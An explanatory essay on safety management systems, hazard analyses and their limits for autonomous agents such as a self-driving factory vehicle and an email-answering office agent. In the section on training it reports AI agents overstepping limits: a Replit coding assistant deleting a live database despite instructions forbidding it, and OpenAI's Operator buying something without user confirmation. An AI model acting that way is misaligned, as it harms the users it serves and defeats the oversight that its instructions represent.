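# Safety management systems for autonomous agents whose behaviour depends on the environment

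## What a safety management system is and what it was built to manage

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of policies, risk assessments, checks and training that an organisation uses to keep its operations safe. Airlines, airports, railways and factories all run some form of SMS. The system belongs to the organisation rather than to a machine, and it sets out who is responsible for safety, how staff look for dangers and deal with them, and how managers learn whether the measures worked. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes the aim as reducing risks before they lead to accidents. The approach developed around equipment whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance and people who can learn a procedure, and it is less well suited to machines or programs that choose their own actions.

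### From fixed design rules to Annex 19

The origins of the idea are clearest in aviation. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2018) divides the history into four rough eras. Until the late 1960s investigators looked mainly at technical failures, and the remedy was to improve the aircraft. From the early 1970s they also looked at the people at the controls, though usually as individuals. The industry did not accept until the 1990s that an airline's culture and policies shape what its pilots and mechanics do, and the term "organizational accident" dates from then. Since about 2000 the focus has widened again to include the interfaces between organisations.

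The rules changed too. Under the older approach, a manufacturer showed that its design complied with fixed requirements. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example, still in force, that an aircraft must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however unlikely that failure is. Such a rule makes the aircraft safer but doesn't address problems such as an understaffed maintenance shift. According to the paper, regulators came to see between the late 1990s and the 2010s that compliance alone could not prevent accidents in which human factors, procedures and technology interact. They began to expect companies to look for hazards themselves, estimate the likelihood and severity of the consequences, and keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than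 it was worth.

ICAO published its first safety management manual in 2006, and in March of that year a conference of aviation directors in Montréal called for a dedicated set of standards. The result was Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The ICAO Council adopted the annex on 25 February 2013, and it became applicable that November. Its first edition, ICAO's *Safety Management* (2013), largely collected existing provisions from six other annexes. It obliged states to require an SMS from airlines, aircraft designers and manufacturers, maintenance firms, air traffic services, certified aerodromes and some training schools.

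From 26 November 2026, ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends SMS requirements to certified heliports and to operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally. It also recommends that states consider an SMS for any other part of aviation where they see the need, such as baggage and ramp handling. ICAO still treats compliance with fixed rules as the foundation, with the SMS on top.

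### The four parts

Annex 19 divides an SMS into four components containing twelve elements in total. McDermid and Parsons (2023), in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, find the same four components in the British and American aviation regulators' definitions.

The first component, safety policy and objectives, is mostly about authority. A senior executive accountable for the whole system signs the policy. It covers how staff report safety problems, which behaviour is unacceptable, and when the organisation will not discipline someone for a mistake. The organisation appoints a safety manager and decides which levels of management may accept a risk as tolerable. The component also includes emergency planning and the SMS manual. The 2025 amendment added the word "resources" to its title.

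Risk management is the part most people think of as safety work. Staff identify hazards, both from past incidents and by looking ahead, then assess each one and decide what to do about it. ICAO now specifies that the search must include hazards at the interfaces between the organisation's departments and with outside firms.

Through assurance, the organisation measures its safety performance against its own objectives and tests whether its safeguards work in practice. It also has to examine changes, such as a new aircraft type or a new contractor, for the risks they bring. The findings go back into risk management, so a hazard that nobody foresaw at the start should enter the list once someone reports it.

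The last part, promotion, consists of training and communication. Staff should learn about safety-critical matters and why a procedure exists or has changed.

Rail has a very similar arrangement, and its regulators state the aim more boldly. McDermid and Parsons quote the European Union Agency for Railways, which says an SMS gives an organisation confidence that it "controls and will continue to control all the risks" of its activities, "under all conditions". That standard is demanding even for a railway, where vehicles run on fixed tracks.

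### Hazard, risk and safeguard

A hazard is a source or condition that can lead to harm. For aviation, ICAO defines it as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Touzet and colleagues take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product safety standards. A safeguard is anything that stops a hazard from causing harm or lessens the harm. Engineers also call safeguards barriers, controls or protection layers.

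In a factory where a driverless cart follows a wire under the floor, the moving, loaded cart is the hazard. The risk depends on how often people cross the cart's lane and how badly a collision would injure them. A bumper that cuts the power on contact and a rule against stepping into the lane are both safeguards.

Many organisations decide which risks need action by using a risk matrix, a grid that plots probability against severity. If the combination of the two is unacceptable, the risk needs a safeguard that lowers one or both. ICAO's *Safety Management Fundamentals* gives the example of Incheon airport in South Korea, whose matrix expresses severity in casualties, money and lost operations, such as an airport closure. Ground handlers reportedly became more careful once they could see the consequences of an accident.

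Organisations rarely rely on a single safeguard. ICAO explains why with psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of defence has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Some holes are errors by people on the front line. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as a manager's equipment decision that does no visible damage for years.

### The order of preference among safeguards

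Safeguards differ in how much one can trust them, and workplace regulators rank them accordingly. HSE's *Using personal protective equipment (PPE) to control risks at work*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive in Britain, lists five levels, from most to least effective. Applied to the cart, they might look like this:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard. The factory places the two machines side by side and needs no cart.
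2. Substitution: replace the hazard with a lesser one, here a lighter and slower cart.
3. Engineering controls: isolate people from the hazard, for instance with a fence along the lane.
4. Administrative controls: change the way people work, so that the cart runs only between shifts.
5. Personal protective equipment: give the workers steel-capped boots.

*Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American public health agency CDC, has the same five levels in the same order. The order makes sense because a fence works whether or not anyone is paying attention, while a rule or a pair of boots works only if each worker remembers it every day. An employer can combine levels. *Hazard and Risk*, from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS), advises starting at the top, considering whether each level is feasible, and working down until the measures together protect the worker adequately.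 One Canadian standard adds a level for alarms and warning signs between engineering and administrative controls.

Machine designers follow a shorter order, the three-step method of ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety. Step one is inherently safe design, such as giving the cart rounded edges and a motor too weak to exceed walking pace. Step two adds protective devices such as guards, the bumper switch and an emergency stop. Step three informs the user of any remaining risk through warning signs and a manual. A designer may not use a warning in place of a guard. The buyer must then manage the risks described in the manual through its own SMS.

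### The classic hazard analyses

Before anyone can choose safeguards, someone has to find the hazards. A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system can cause harm, and four methods are especially common:

- HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis): a team goes through a design part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to each quantity, asking what would cause that deviation and what would follow from it.
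- FMECA (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis): analysts list the ways each component can fail, trace the effects on the whole, and rank the failures by how critical they are.
- Fault tree: analysts start from one unwanted event and work backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates.
- Bow-tie: a single diagram puts a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with the safeguards drawn along the paths.

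An FMECA of the cart would start with the failure of a part, such as a bumper switch that sticks. Teams commonly rank such failures by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, often on a scale of 1 to 10. A sticking switch scored 8, 2 and 6 would have a risk priority number of 96 and rank above a fault that scored 40. A fault tree would start with the accident, "cart injures a person", and work back to its causes. An AND gate would show that two conditions must hold together for the accident to happen, a person being in the lane and the bumper failing. Touzet and colleagues note that a fault tree also yields the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to produce the accident. All of these methods need an account of what the system is supposed to do, because a failure or deviation is a departure from that intended behaviour.

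### How the system manages people

ICAO acknowledges that people are the least predictable element in aviation, affected by fatigue, hunger, noise and changes of motivation, and "not standardized to the same degree as hardware". Because people are not built to a design specification, an SMS manages them by other means.

Training and competence checks come before the work. Under Annex 19, each company must run a training programme that makes staff competent for their safety duties and is tailored to each person's involvement. ICAO expects state authorities to make sure that individuals meet the set requirements before they use a licence. It also wants the company to tell staff what behaviour it expects and how it will respond if they don't comply, keep enough people on duty, and review whether the training works.

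Supervision continues after work has started because daily practice drifts from written procedure. ICAO draws on Scott Snook, who argued that this gap is inevitable in any system. Planners assume that the technology will be available, that staff will be competent and motivated, and that procedures will govern the work. When a procedure proves impossible to follow under some conditions, or equipment does not perform as predicted, people improvise. Their workarounds usually keep the operation going, but sometimes bypass a safeguard. Audits and observation of normal work can reveal the gap, which is easier to correct when found early.

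Under an SMS, organisations manage people's behaviour in large part by talking with them. When supervisors find that someone has not followed a procedure, they are supposed to ask why, and to assume that most people are trying to get the job done. This depends on staff being able to explain themselves and willing to report their own mistakes, which is why ICAO calls it fundamental that they trust the organisation not to punish honest errors.

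### Autonomous agents and two examples

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions from what it senses or reads, without a person directing each one. Some industries use the word more strictly. McDermid and Parsons point out that British civil aviation calls a system autonomous only if no human can intervene, and calls one with a remote operator on the link "automatic with high authority". The broader sense is more useful here because many agents work on their own for most of the day with somebody able to step in.

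Nobody can say what such an agent will do without also describing its surroundings, so an organisation approves it only within operating limits, which are the places, conditions and tasks for which it is fit. The car industry calls these limits the operational design domain. McDermid and Parsons give examples such as bans on running outside working hours and on entering terrain where a vehicle is likely to get stuck. Limits can also be temporary. For example, a site may close some areas to a faulty vehicle after staff find the fault.

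Two agents will serve as examples throughout. One comes from a case study in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), in which Colin Chambers of HSE's science division tries out adapted versions of the classic hazard analyses on a small self-driving flatbed vehicle. The vehicle works inside a manufacturing cell, delivering raw materials to the processing machines and taking finished parts to the next station. Instead of following guide wires or magnetic tracks, it uses cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance by laser light, to cross a shop floor that changes constantly. It has to avoid people, pallets, moving equipment and other vehicles of its kind. Its route may depend on where someone left a pallet that morning, whereas an engineer could draw the wire-guided cart's route on a floor plan. An AI "black box", a program whose reasoning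 people cannot readily inspect, makes every decision about steering and speed. The safeguards in Chambers's worksheets include emergency stop buttons, a remote override for a human operator and zones in which the vehicle must slow down.

The other agent is a hypothetical program at a company that sells to the public. It reads incoming mail, looks up customers in a database and sends replies without a clerk approving each one. It can send one customer's records to another or promise a refund the company does not owe, though it cannot physically injure anyone. Its next action depends on the content of the latest message, which anyone with the company's address can write. Its operating limits are permissions that specify which mailboxes it may read, which records it may open and whom it may write to.

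## Why fixed hazards and trained people are the wrong models for autonomous agents

A safety management system controls the hazards of equipment and trains the people who work with it, but neither approach suits autonomous agents well. Hazard control assumes that a hazard belongs to a particular thing or place, does not change after assessment, and causes harm only when something breaks. Training assumes that learners understand the reasons for a rule, apply a lesson to cases the trainer never mentioned, and change slowly. All six assumptions are less reliable for agents. Safety specialists disagree about how much this matters, partly because workplaces had some of the same problems long before AI.

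### Harm depends on both the action and the surroundings

The wire-guided cart can only hit someone who is in its lane, so the hazard has a fixed place. The self-driving vehicle has no lane. What it does depends on what its sensors have picked up so far:

aₜ = f(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

Here o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to time t, f is the program that turns observations into actions, and aₜ is the resulting action. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on that action and on sₜ, the actual state of the surroundings:

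harm = h(aₜ, sₜ)

An assessor therefore cannot label an action or a place as dangerous in isolation. Turning left is harmless in an empty aisle but may be fatal when a fitter is kneeling there. The office agent is doing its job when it emails an account statement to the account holder, but sending the same file to someone else is a data breach. The agent's observations are also incomplete, so an action may suit what the sensors registered and still be wrong for what is there.

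Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, called one family of such cases "object interaction hazards". They arise when an object a robot is handling interacts with another object nearby. A hot workpiece and a drum of solvent may each be acceptable on a shop floor until a robot puts one beside the other. According to Ertle, neither the research nor the robot standards of the time dealt with these hazards.

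The number of pairings grows quickly. Suppose an assessor describes the vehicle's surroundings by ten conditions, such as the lighting, the floor finish, the load and the distance to the nearest person, and allows four values for each. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute each, assessing them all would take about two years of non-stop work. The vehicle's action depends on its past observations as well as the latest one, so the order of events may matter too. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of just two such combinations.

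Engineers do not normally test every combination. If harm never depended on more than two conditions at once, they would need to cover only 720 pairs of values. With conventional software, they can also test values at the edges of a range and infer what happens in between. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why such inferences are unsafe for AI. The edges may be impossible to identify for a task such as "find the people in this image", and AI programs have shown defects far from any edge that testers would have expected. The million combinations are therefore a problem mainly because engineers have no reliable way to reduce them to a few hundred.

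### Hazards that change, and harm without a broken part

A conventional machine's operating limits can be a list of ranges, such as a temperature between 5 and 35 degrees. Ranges aren't enough for a program trained on data, because it tends to perform best on whatever was common in that data. Adelard concludes that the limits must also describe how often each condition occurs. Suppose the factory vehicle was trained in a plant where few pallets had shiny plastic wrapping, and a new customer wants every pallet wrapped. Each pallet is still within the approved limits, but the vehicle may make more mistakes than it did in the tests.

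This is a form of drift, a gradual change in surroundings or data that makes an agent perform worse than when it was tested. A worn sensor can have the same effect. Chambers found that reassessing risks at fixed intervals, or after a trigger such as an incident, can miss risks that change over time. Participants in a series of American workshops had reached a similar view. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) summed this up by calling assurance "context-dependent and not once and for all". It also pointed out that an agent's surroundings may contain adversaries who can change them on purpose.

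Harm can also occur while every part is working. In one line of Chambers's worksheet for the factory vehicle, glare from a reflective floor leads the vision system to classify the floor as open space. The route planner plots a path on that basis, and the vehicle runs into a structure or a person. The camera, computer and motors have all worked as designed. Chambers also lists a miscalibrated sensor as a possible cause, which a maintenance check could find. But glare alone is enough to cause the collision, and in that case a maintenance check would find no fault.

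Classic hazard analyses need a complete statement of intended behaviour, which nobody can write for many AI tasks. Adelard observes that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably program the task conventionally and would not need AI. The training data serve as the specification instead, but may not match what the designer meant. Without a complete specification, analysts cannot list every failure, and sometimes cannot agree on whether an action was a failure.

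### What training takes for granted

An autonomous agent can be instructed in plain English, tested and corrected like an employee, but its instructions give a weaker guarantee than staff training does. Companies teach staff the reasons for a rule because people who understand the reasons usually follow the rule when nobody is watching. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

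Adelard warns that fluent text leads users to credit a program with understanding it may not have. Its report describes language models as continuing text by statistical likelihood, without a proper notion of the subject. That description is disputable for the strongest current models. Even if those models understand a good deal, the safety problem remains, because the company lacks evidence that a stated reason will govern the agent's behaviour every time. When an employee breaks a rule, a supervisor can ask why and learn something useful. An agent will also give an explanation, but Adelard doubts that AI programs can meaningfully explain what caused their behaviour.

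Correcting a trained program also differs from correcting a person. A supervisor who tells a clerk not to quote account numbers to callers expects the clerk to treat passport numbers the same way and to do the rest of the job as before. Engineers correct a trained program by changing its data or its algorithm. According to Adelard, this alters the program's behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled correctly before, and is likely to introduce new errors. No one can predict where those errors will be, except in the simplest programs.

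### Four sources of unpredictability

People call agents unpredictable for several reasons, which need different remedies. The function f may include randomness, it may react sharply to small differences in the observations, it may alter itself while in service, or the supplier may replace it.

The same agent can act differently when given the same input twice. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which should remove the deliberate randomness, but results still varied. One possible reason is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the arithmetic, and that order can change with the number of other customers using the server.

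The researchers measured the variation by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaging the results. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was modest at best, even among the newest models. Some of the variation may still be ordinary randomness, because users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models and the researchers had to run them at their default settings.

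**Sensitivity to small differences.** Even a perfectly repeatable program can act differently on two inputs that look alike to a person. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, just as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Many models did noticeably worse on the reworded tasks. The same models coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, the kind of disturbance that engineers traditionally test for. In a machine, sensitivity can make a controller swing back and forth in response to slight sensor noise.

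Some programs keep learning from the data they encounter in service. To approve one, an assessor would have to show that every way it might later behave is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases and would restrict such programs to uses where any future behaviour is tolerable.

When a supplier updates a trained program, the new version can behave differently in ways that have no apparent connection to the intended change. Adelard notes that even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a significantly different program. Engineers have to repeat nearly all the tests on a trained program after an update, whereas with conventional software they can usually show which functions a repair affects and repeat only the relevant tests. If the office agent relies on a language model hosted by another company, the agent's behaviour could change overnight without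 anyone in the office having touched it.

### Why a passed test says less about an agent

A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour, and the licence then lasts for decades. The examiner can generalise from so little because people are alike in many ways. Someone who brakes for a child in a red coat will also brake for a child in a blue one. Developers need separate evidence that a trained program will generalise in this way, and the usual tests do not supply it. They commonly train the program on part of their data and test it on the rest. If none of the pictures in the data come from the night shift, a vehicle can score very well and still perform badly at night.

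Chance weakens the evidence further. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time will usually pass a single trial, but will pass five in a row only about one time in three. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability over the 24 months of model releases they studied. Reliability improved moderately on a simulated customer service desk and hardly at all on a set of general assistant tasks. The study used only two benchmarks, with one software framework for each, so other agents may do better. Recent models broke the service desk's rules much less often than older ones, though the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

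Co-workers have a similar problem learning an agent's habits. People who have worked beside a forklift driver for some months know roughly what the driver will do, and the driver seldom changes overnight. After an agent is updated, some of its operator's experience is of the old version. The operator's trust may also rest on easy cases, or on how the agent performed before conditions changed. Adelard warns that such trust can carry over to cases where the agent is less reliable. An agent may also reach its goal by a route that no person would choose, so its first few moves can be hard to tell from a malfunction. These are some of the reasons human supervision can fail.

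### The ExamAI argument and later work

The German research project ExamAI applied this line of thought to the rules for machine safety. Adler and Klaes (2022) set out the argument in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* and discussed it in a workshop with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. They applied it first to the three-step method of ISO 12100, especially its first two steps, safe design and protective devices.

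Inherently safe design works, but it often makes an autonomous machine much less useful. A robot arm that can never move fast or grip hard is safe but slow. Traditional protective devices also make a mobile robot less useful, because they are simple and stop it where a short detour would have been enough. Manufacturers are therefore tempted to use safety functions that respond to the situation, for instance by steering around a person. Adler and Klaes point out that such functions depend on many unstated assumptions about how fast people move, what might hide them from the sensors and which objects are likely to turn up. If engineers design a robot for an open work yard without considering cyclists, they may give it an evasive manoeuvre that is wrong for cyclists. The function would then cause harm even though it met its specification.

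The other half of the argument concerns safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how dependable a safety function must be on a scale from 1 to 4. An engineer works out the level from the risk, then looks up in a table which development and testing measures that level requires. The tables that ExamAI examined were written for conventional programming. Adler and Klaes argue that adding tables for AI would not be easy, because the standards don't specify how effective a software measure has to be, so there is nothing to compare an AI measure with. Trained programs also fall far short of the numerical targets. A SIL 4 function may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, whereas trained programs typically misclassified between one input in ten and one in 1,000.

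That comparison is somewhat too harsh. Each lower level allows ten times as many failures, so one error in 1,000 would be within the range for SIL 2, and Adler and Klaes say that factory machinery is generally less safety-critical than the fields with the strictest requirements. A vehicle also takes many images of a person as it approaches, so misclassifying one image need not make the safety function fail. However, the standards apply their numerical targets only to random hardware faults and treat every software fault as a design error, so a low error rate would not by itself qualify a trained program for any level. Adler and Klaes proposed relying instead on a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

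Later work has mostly supported the diagnosis. In *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, De Koning (2025) identified six areas in which it is hard to show that highly automated machines for construction, mining, forestry and farming comply with European safety rules. Two of these are behaviour that comes from data and the limited reach of formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification. A new EU Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive in January 2027 and adds software to the definition of machinery. De Koning thinks it has made compliance harder for manufacturers for now, because it is unclear which standards they should follow.

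Researchers agree less on the remedy. Topcu and colleagues called for a major rethink instead of reusing existing practices. Chambers, by contrast, concluded that engineers can adapt the classic hazard analyses to simple AI systems as a first step. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, take a middle position and say that extensions to conventional methods may narrow the gap with ordinary safety-critical systems if engineers combine them in one framework. Safety cases also still have support. Hawkins and McDermid (2026), in *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, propose a single safety case that covers ethics, system safety and the AI itself, and their examples include autonomous factory vehicles.

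The office agent is also difficult to assess because established methods judge a system for a defined use, and a language model has no single use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, warn that the way developers build such general-purpose systems can take them outside the limits of those methods.

### Three objections

Workplaces already manage things that nobody can predict, such as bulls, high winds, and tired or distracted staff. A farmer can put up a strong fence without knowing everything a bull might do, and a port can stop its cranes above a certain wind speed. Unpredictability alone therefore does not make an agent unmanageable. Adelard recommends something close to the farmer's solution when it suggests a robot in an enclosed space as one of the few fully autonomous uses that an operator could justify at present.

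The comparison with cattle has limits, though. Farmers have centuries of experience with cattle, but a software update can change how an agent behaves. A flaw in a new version also reaches every vehicle in the fleet at once, unlike a mistake by one tired worker. And a fence is of little use if the agent's job is to work among people.

Another objection is that software is repeatable as long as nobody changes it. Adelard itself says that an AI component, like any other software, gives the same output for the same input. A company could buy a vehicle whose program does not learn in service, refuse updates and run everything on the vehicle's own computer. This would remove two of the four sources of unpredictability and probably most of a third, chance. The results of Rabanser and colleagues come from language models on shared servers, so they provide little evidence about a fixed program on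 a dedicated machine.

Freezing the software still leaves the agent sensitive to its inputs. A camera almost never records the same image twice, so a guarantee that covers only identical inputs rarely applies on a shop floor. The surroundings can also change after the software is frozen. A company that refuses all updates would also miss security fixes.

The third objection is that hazard lists were never complete. *Unknown Risk* (Lindhout, 2019) describes a "scenario gap" in the chemical industry between the accidents that companies' safety management systems foresee and the major accidents that happen. In the Netherlands and Belgium, the threat from such accidents had stayed almost constant for some 35 years. *Reducing unknown risk* (Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues, 2020) argues that the scenario gap accounts for a significant part of this plateau, but it is a literature review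 and does not measure the effect.

They describe five pitfalls behind the gap:

- Companies carry out poor safety studies, for example by analysing one unlikely worst case in place of many smaller and likelier accidents.
- Experts recognise a scenario but consider it too improbable to be worth the cost of prevention.
- Nobody fully understands some of the dangers.
- People declare certain accidents unforeseeable because so many conditions could combine to cause them.
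- Assessments are snapshots, while the risks keep changing.

All of these apply to chemical plants. Lindhout and colleagues conclude that safety managers can never finish identifying hazards. If that is right, critics cannot fault an SMS for failing to identify every hazard with agents, since it never did so with chemical plants. The European rail agency's ambition to control every risk was already unachievable when people drove all the trains.

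The designers of a chemical plant, however, can say what each valve should do, so a team that finds a missing scenario by searching more thoroughly or learning from an accident elsewhere can add it and check whether the plant's safeguards cover it. With a trained program, the team often cannot predict what the program will do in the new scenario without testing it, and the next version may behave differently.

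### What survives of the argument

The objections leave the premises about agents largely intact but weaken the conclusion. Most of an SMS does not depend on a complete hazard list. An agent still needs an accountable executive, an incident reporting system and someone with the authority to take it out of service. ICAO already expects companies to assess the risks of any change. A software update is a change, so the existing procedure can cover it if the supplier announces it in time.

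The idea that a hazard belongs to a thing is also partly true of agents. A loaded vehicle can crush a foot whatever its software does. Too many events to list could lead the factory vehicle to hit someone, but it can do only a few kinds of serious harm: it can strike people, trap them or drop its load on them. The office agent can disclose records, make promises and send money or messages to the wrong place. A safeguard that acts on the harm itself, such as capping the vehicle's speed or denying the office agent permission to issue refunds, works even if nobody foresaw the events that would lead to that harm.

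A finished hazard list or a passed test can no longer be treated as sufficient grounds for letting an agent work unrestricted, because both become weaker evidence of safety as the agent becomes able to do more. Adelard distinguishes programs that only inform or advise a person, programs that control something within narrow bounds, and fully autonomous programs that plan long sequences of actions. It considers a complete list of possible actions unlikely to be achievable for fully autonomous programs, and it wants the nuclear industry to develop its methods on the more limited kinds first.

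## First view: extend the existing system

Many safety engineers think an organisation should keep the SMS it has and add whatever autonomy requires. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, write that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", although those processes need extra methods, especially where a trained program perceives or makes decisions. For example, engineers should still look for any single failure that could cause an accident, whether the machine is a press or a self-driving vehicle. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* likewise suggests that companies use it to supplement their SMS. It concentrates on matters specific to autonomy and leaves general engineering to existing standards.

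This approach is appealing for practical reasons. A factory that buys one self-driving vehicle already has a safety manager, an incident form and a training budget. A second system just for the vehicle would leave people unsure which rules apply when the vehicle and a forklift meet.

### The "SMS delta"

McDermid and Parsons give the most detailed account of what to add. They describe SODA (Safety of Deployed Autonomous Systems), a framework that the University of York was developing in 2023. It produces an "SMS delta", the set of changes a site must make to its SMS before it can safely operate a particular autonomous system. For each activity, such as commissioning, the site's own safety managers and engineers would follow a series of steps with stated inputs and outputs, write fragments of procedure along the way, and assemble these into a document in the company's usual format.

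McDermid and Parsons expect the supplier to deliver the machine with a safety case for the product and some general manuals, but probably no safety case for the buyer's site. The buyer therefore has to supply the local facts, including a map with no-go areas, the places where radio reception fails, the charging station's position, the machine's tasks and the scenarios that could be hazardous.

Deployment then goes through four stages:

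1. Commissioning, with pilots and trials.
2. Operation by remote control, perhaps with some autonomy.
3. Fully autonomous service.
4. Withdrawal from service.

Full safety documents are unlikely to exist when trials begin, so the site needs extra safeguards at first and can relax them as confidence grows. Withdrawing a robot also needs planning. If the robot patrols for fires, a person or another system has to take over that job before it leaves.

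**Remote control.** Remote control adds a hazard because the operator's commands can conflict with the vehicle's programmed behaviour. If an operator mistakenly steers towards a parked truck, the vehicle may reject the command to avoid a collision. It may also let the operator override some functions but not others. A vehicle can also have several controllers, such as an operations centre and a handheld unit on the shop floor. The site has to write rules for these conflicts and make sure remote operators understand the vehicle's situation before they send a command. It also needs a procedure for "isolating" autonomy, which means switching off the vehicle's ability to act on its own and confirming it is off before anyone cleans, recharges or repairs the vehicle.

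**Monitoring.** Radio links drop out, so staff must decide how long a loss of contact to tolerate and what the vehicle should do after that. A ground vehicle should often stop, but a drone close to its landing site may be safer finishing the flight. Staff also have to store and analyse a large amount of data to find early signs of faults and cases where several machines, each working to specification, create a danger together. McDermid and Parsons give the example of a farm vehicle that always chooses the same route over rough ground. Its repeated trips may turn the ground to mud, which increases the risk.

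**Upgrades.** Suppliers usually send new software over the air. The site needs rules on when an update may take effect, where to test it, how to reverse it, and how to run a fleet with mixed software versions. People who work near the vehicles need a briefing whenever an update changes how the vehicles behave. In nuclear power or aviation, the regulator may want to review every change before it goes live.

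**Skills.** Training could range from a short awareness course for a harmless machine to an examination and a certificate for a large or fast one. It should cover local conditions such as flooding, and foreseeable misuse, such as employees stepping in front of a vehicle to see whether it stops. Some employees may fear for their jobs, and McDermid and Parsons include retraining and support for them in the delta.

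**Incidents.** After an accident, rescuers need independent confirmation that the autonomy is off and that nobody can switch it back on remotely. Investigators need the software, settings and data in the vehicle and the site's systems exactly as they were at the time. The site should agree in advance with the manufacturer on how the manufacturer will help.

SODA is for machines, but much of the delta has an equivalent for the office agent. To isolate its autonomy, the company would suspend the agent's access rights and check that no messages are still waiting to go out. To preserve the evidence, it would keep the agent's instructions, the messages it read and the exact version of the language model. Keeping the model version may be impossible if another company hosts the model and has already replaced it.

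McDermid and Parsons point out two weaknesses in their method. An SMS grows piecemeal over many years, so new procedures may conflict with old ones. Some events may fall outside the system, such as a collision with another robot that should not have been on the site. They therefore recommend a full review of the SMS after making the additions. The additions may also require changes to the machine, which must, for instance, be able to report that its autonomy is off.

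York does not appear to have published SODA as finished guidance. McDermid and Parsons listed it as "in preparation", and a year later McDermid and his colleagues described a York framework of five processes that did not include it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Guidance* page offers SACE for whole systems, AMLAS for machine learning components and a general body of knowledge. The centre succeeded the programme that was developing SODA, and the partnership behind the centre ends in 2028, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. The latest edition of SACE, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers only work done before deployment and explicitly leaves out operational safety management. A manufacturer can therefore follow York's 31 numbered activities to argue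 that its vehicle is safe, but the factory that buys the vehicle has little guidance on operating it safely beyond the lists in a conference paper.

### New guide words for an old method

Chambers applied the same idea to hazard analysis. He kept the usual HAZOP worksheet columns and added guide words for the ways a trained program can go wrong, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". HSE funded the work, but his slides include a disclaimer that they do not change HSE's guidance or necessarily reflect its policy.

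The reflective floor that the factory vehicle took for open space came from the "misinterpretation" row. The row for "overconfidence" concerns a program whose confidence in its own output is higher than its accuracy justifies:

| Worksheet column | Entry for the factory vehicle |
|---|---|
| Part of the system | Path planning |
| Parameter | Model confidence |
| Guide word | Overconfidence |
| Deviation | The vehicle overestimates its clearance from an obstacle and attempts a risky manoeuvre |
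| Possible causes | Poorly validated confidence scores; no measure of uncertainty |
| Consequences | Collision with people or equipment, damaged goods, system lockout |
| Existing safeguards | Human supervision; limits on the zones where the vehicle may drive |
| Recommended action | Confidence scores that people can interpret; uncertainty estimates in the route planner |

The row is useful because it shows that the human supervisor is the only defence against a bad manoeuvre inside a permitted zone, where zone limits do not help. However, the factory cannot carry out the recommended action by itself, since only the supplier can change the route planner. An employer who fills in the worksheet after buying the vehicle may end up with a list of requests to the manufacturer.

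Chambers also adapted FMECA, the method that ranks failures by score. One row of his worksheet covers a vision system that misreads its surroundings because of unfamiliar lighting or an object in an unusual position. The vehicle may then leave its path or fail to detect a person. He scored this 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for detection. Multiplying these gives a risk priority number of 315, the highest of the four failures listed. Contaminated training data came next with 216. An attack on the vehicle's sensors had the maximum severity of 10 but scored only 160, because he rated it as rare.

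These scores are judgements on a conceptual worksheet, and the ranking is sensitive to them. If the team had rated unfamiliar lighting 3 for occurrence, the product would have been 189 and contaminated data would have ranked first. The right occurrence score also depends on the building, so a factory that replaces part of its roof with skylights may raise it in a weekend without changing the vehicle.

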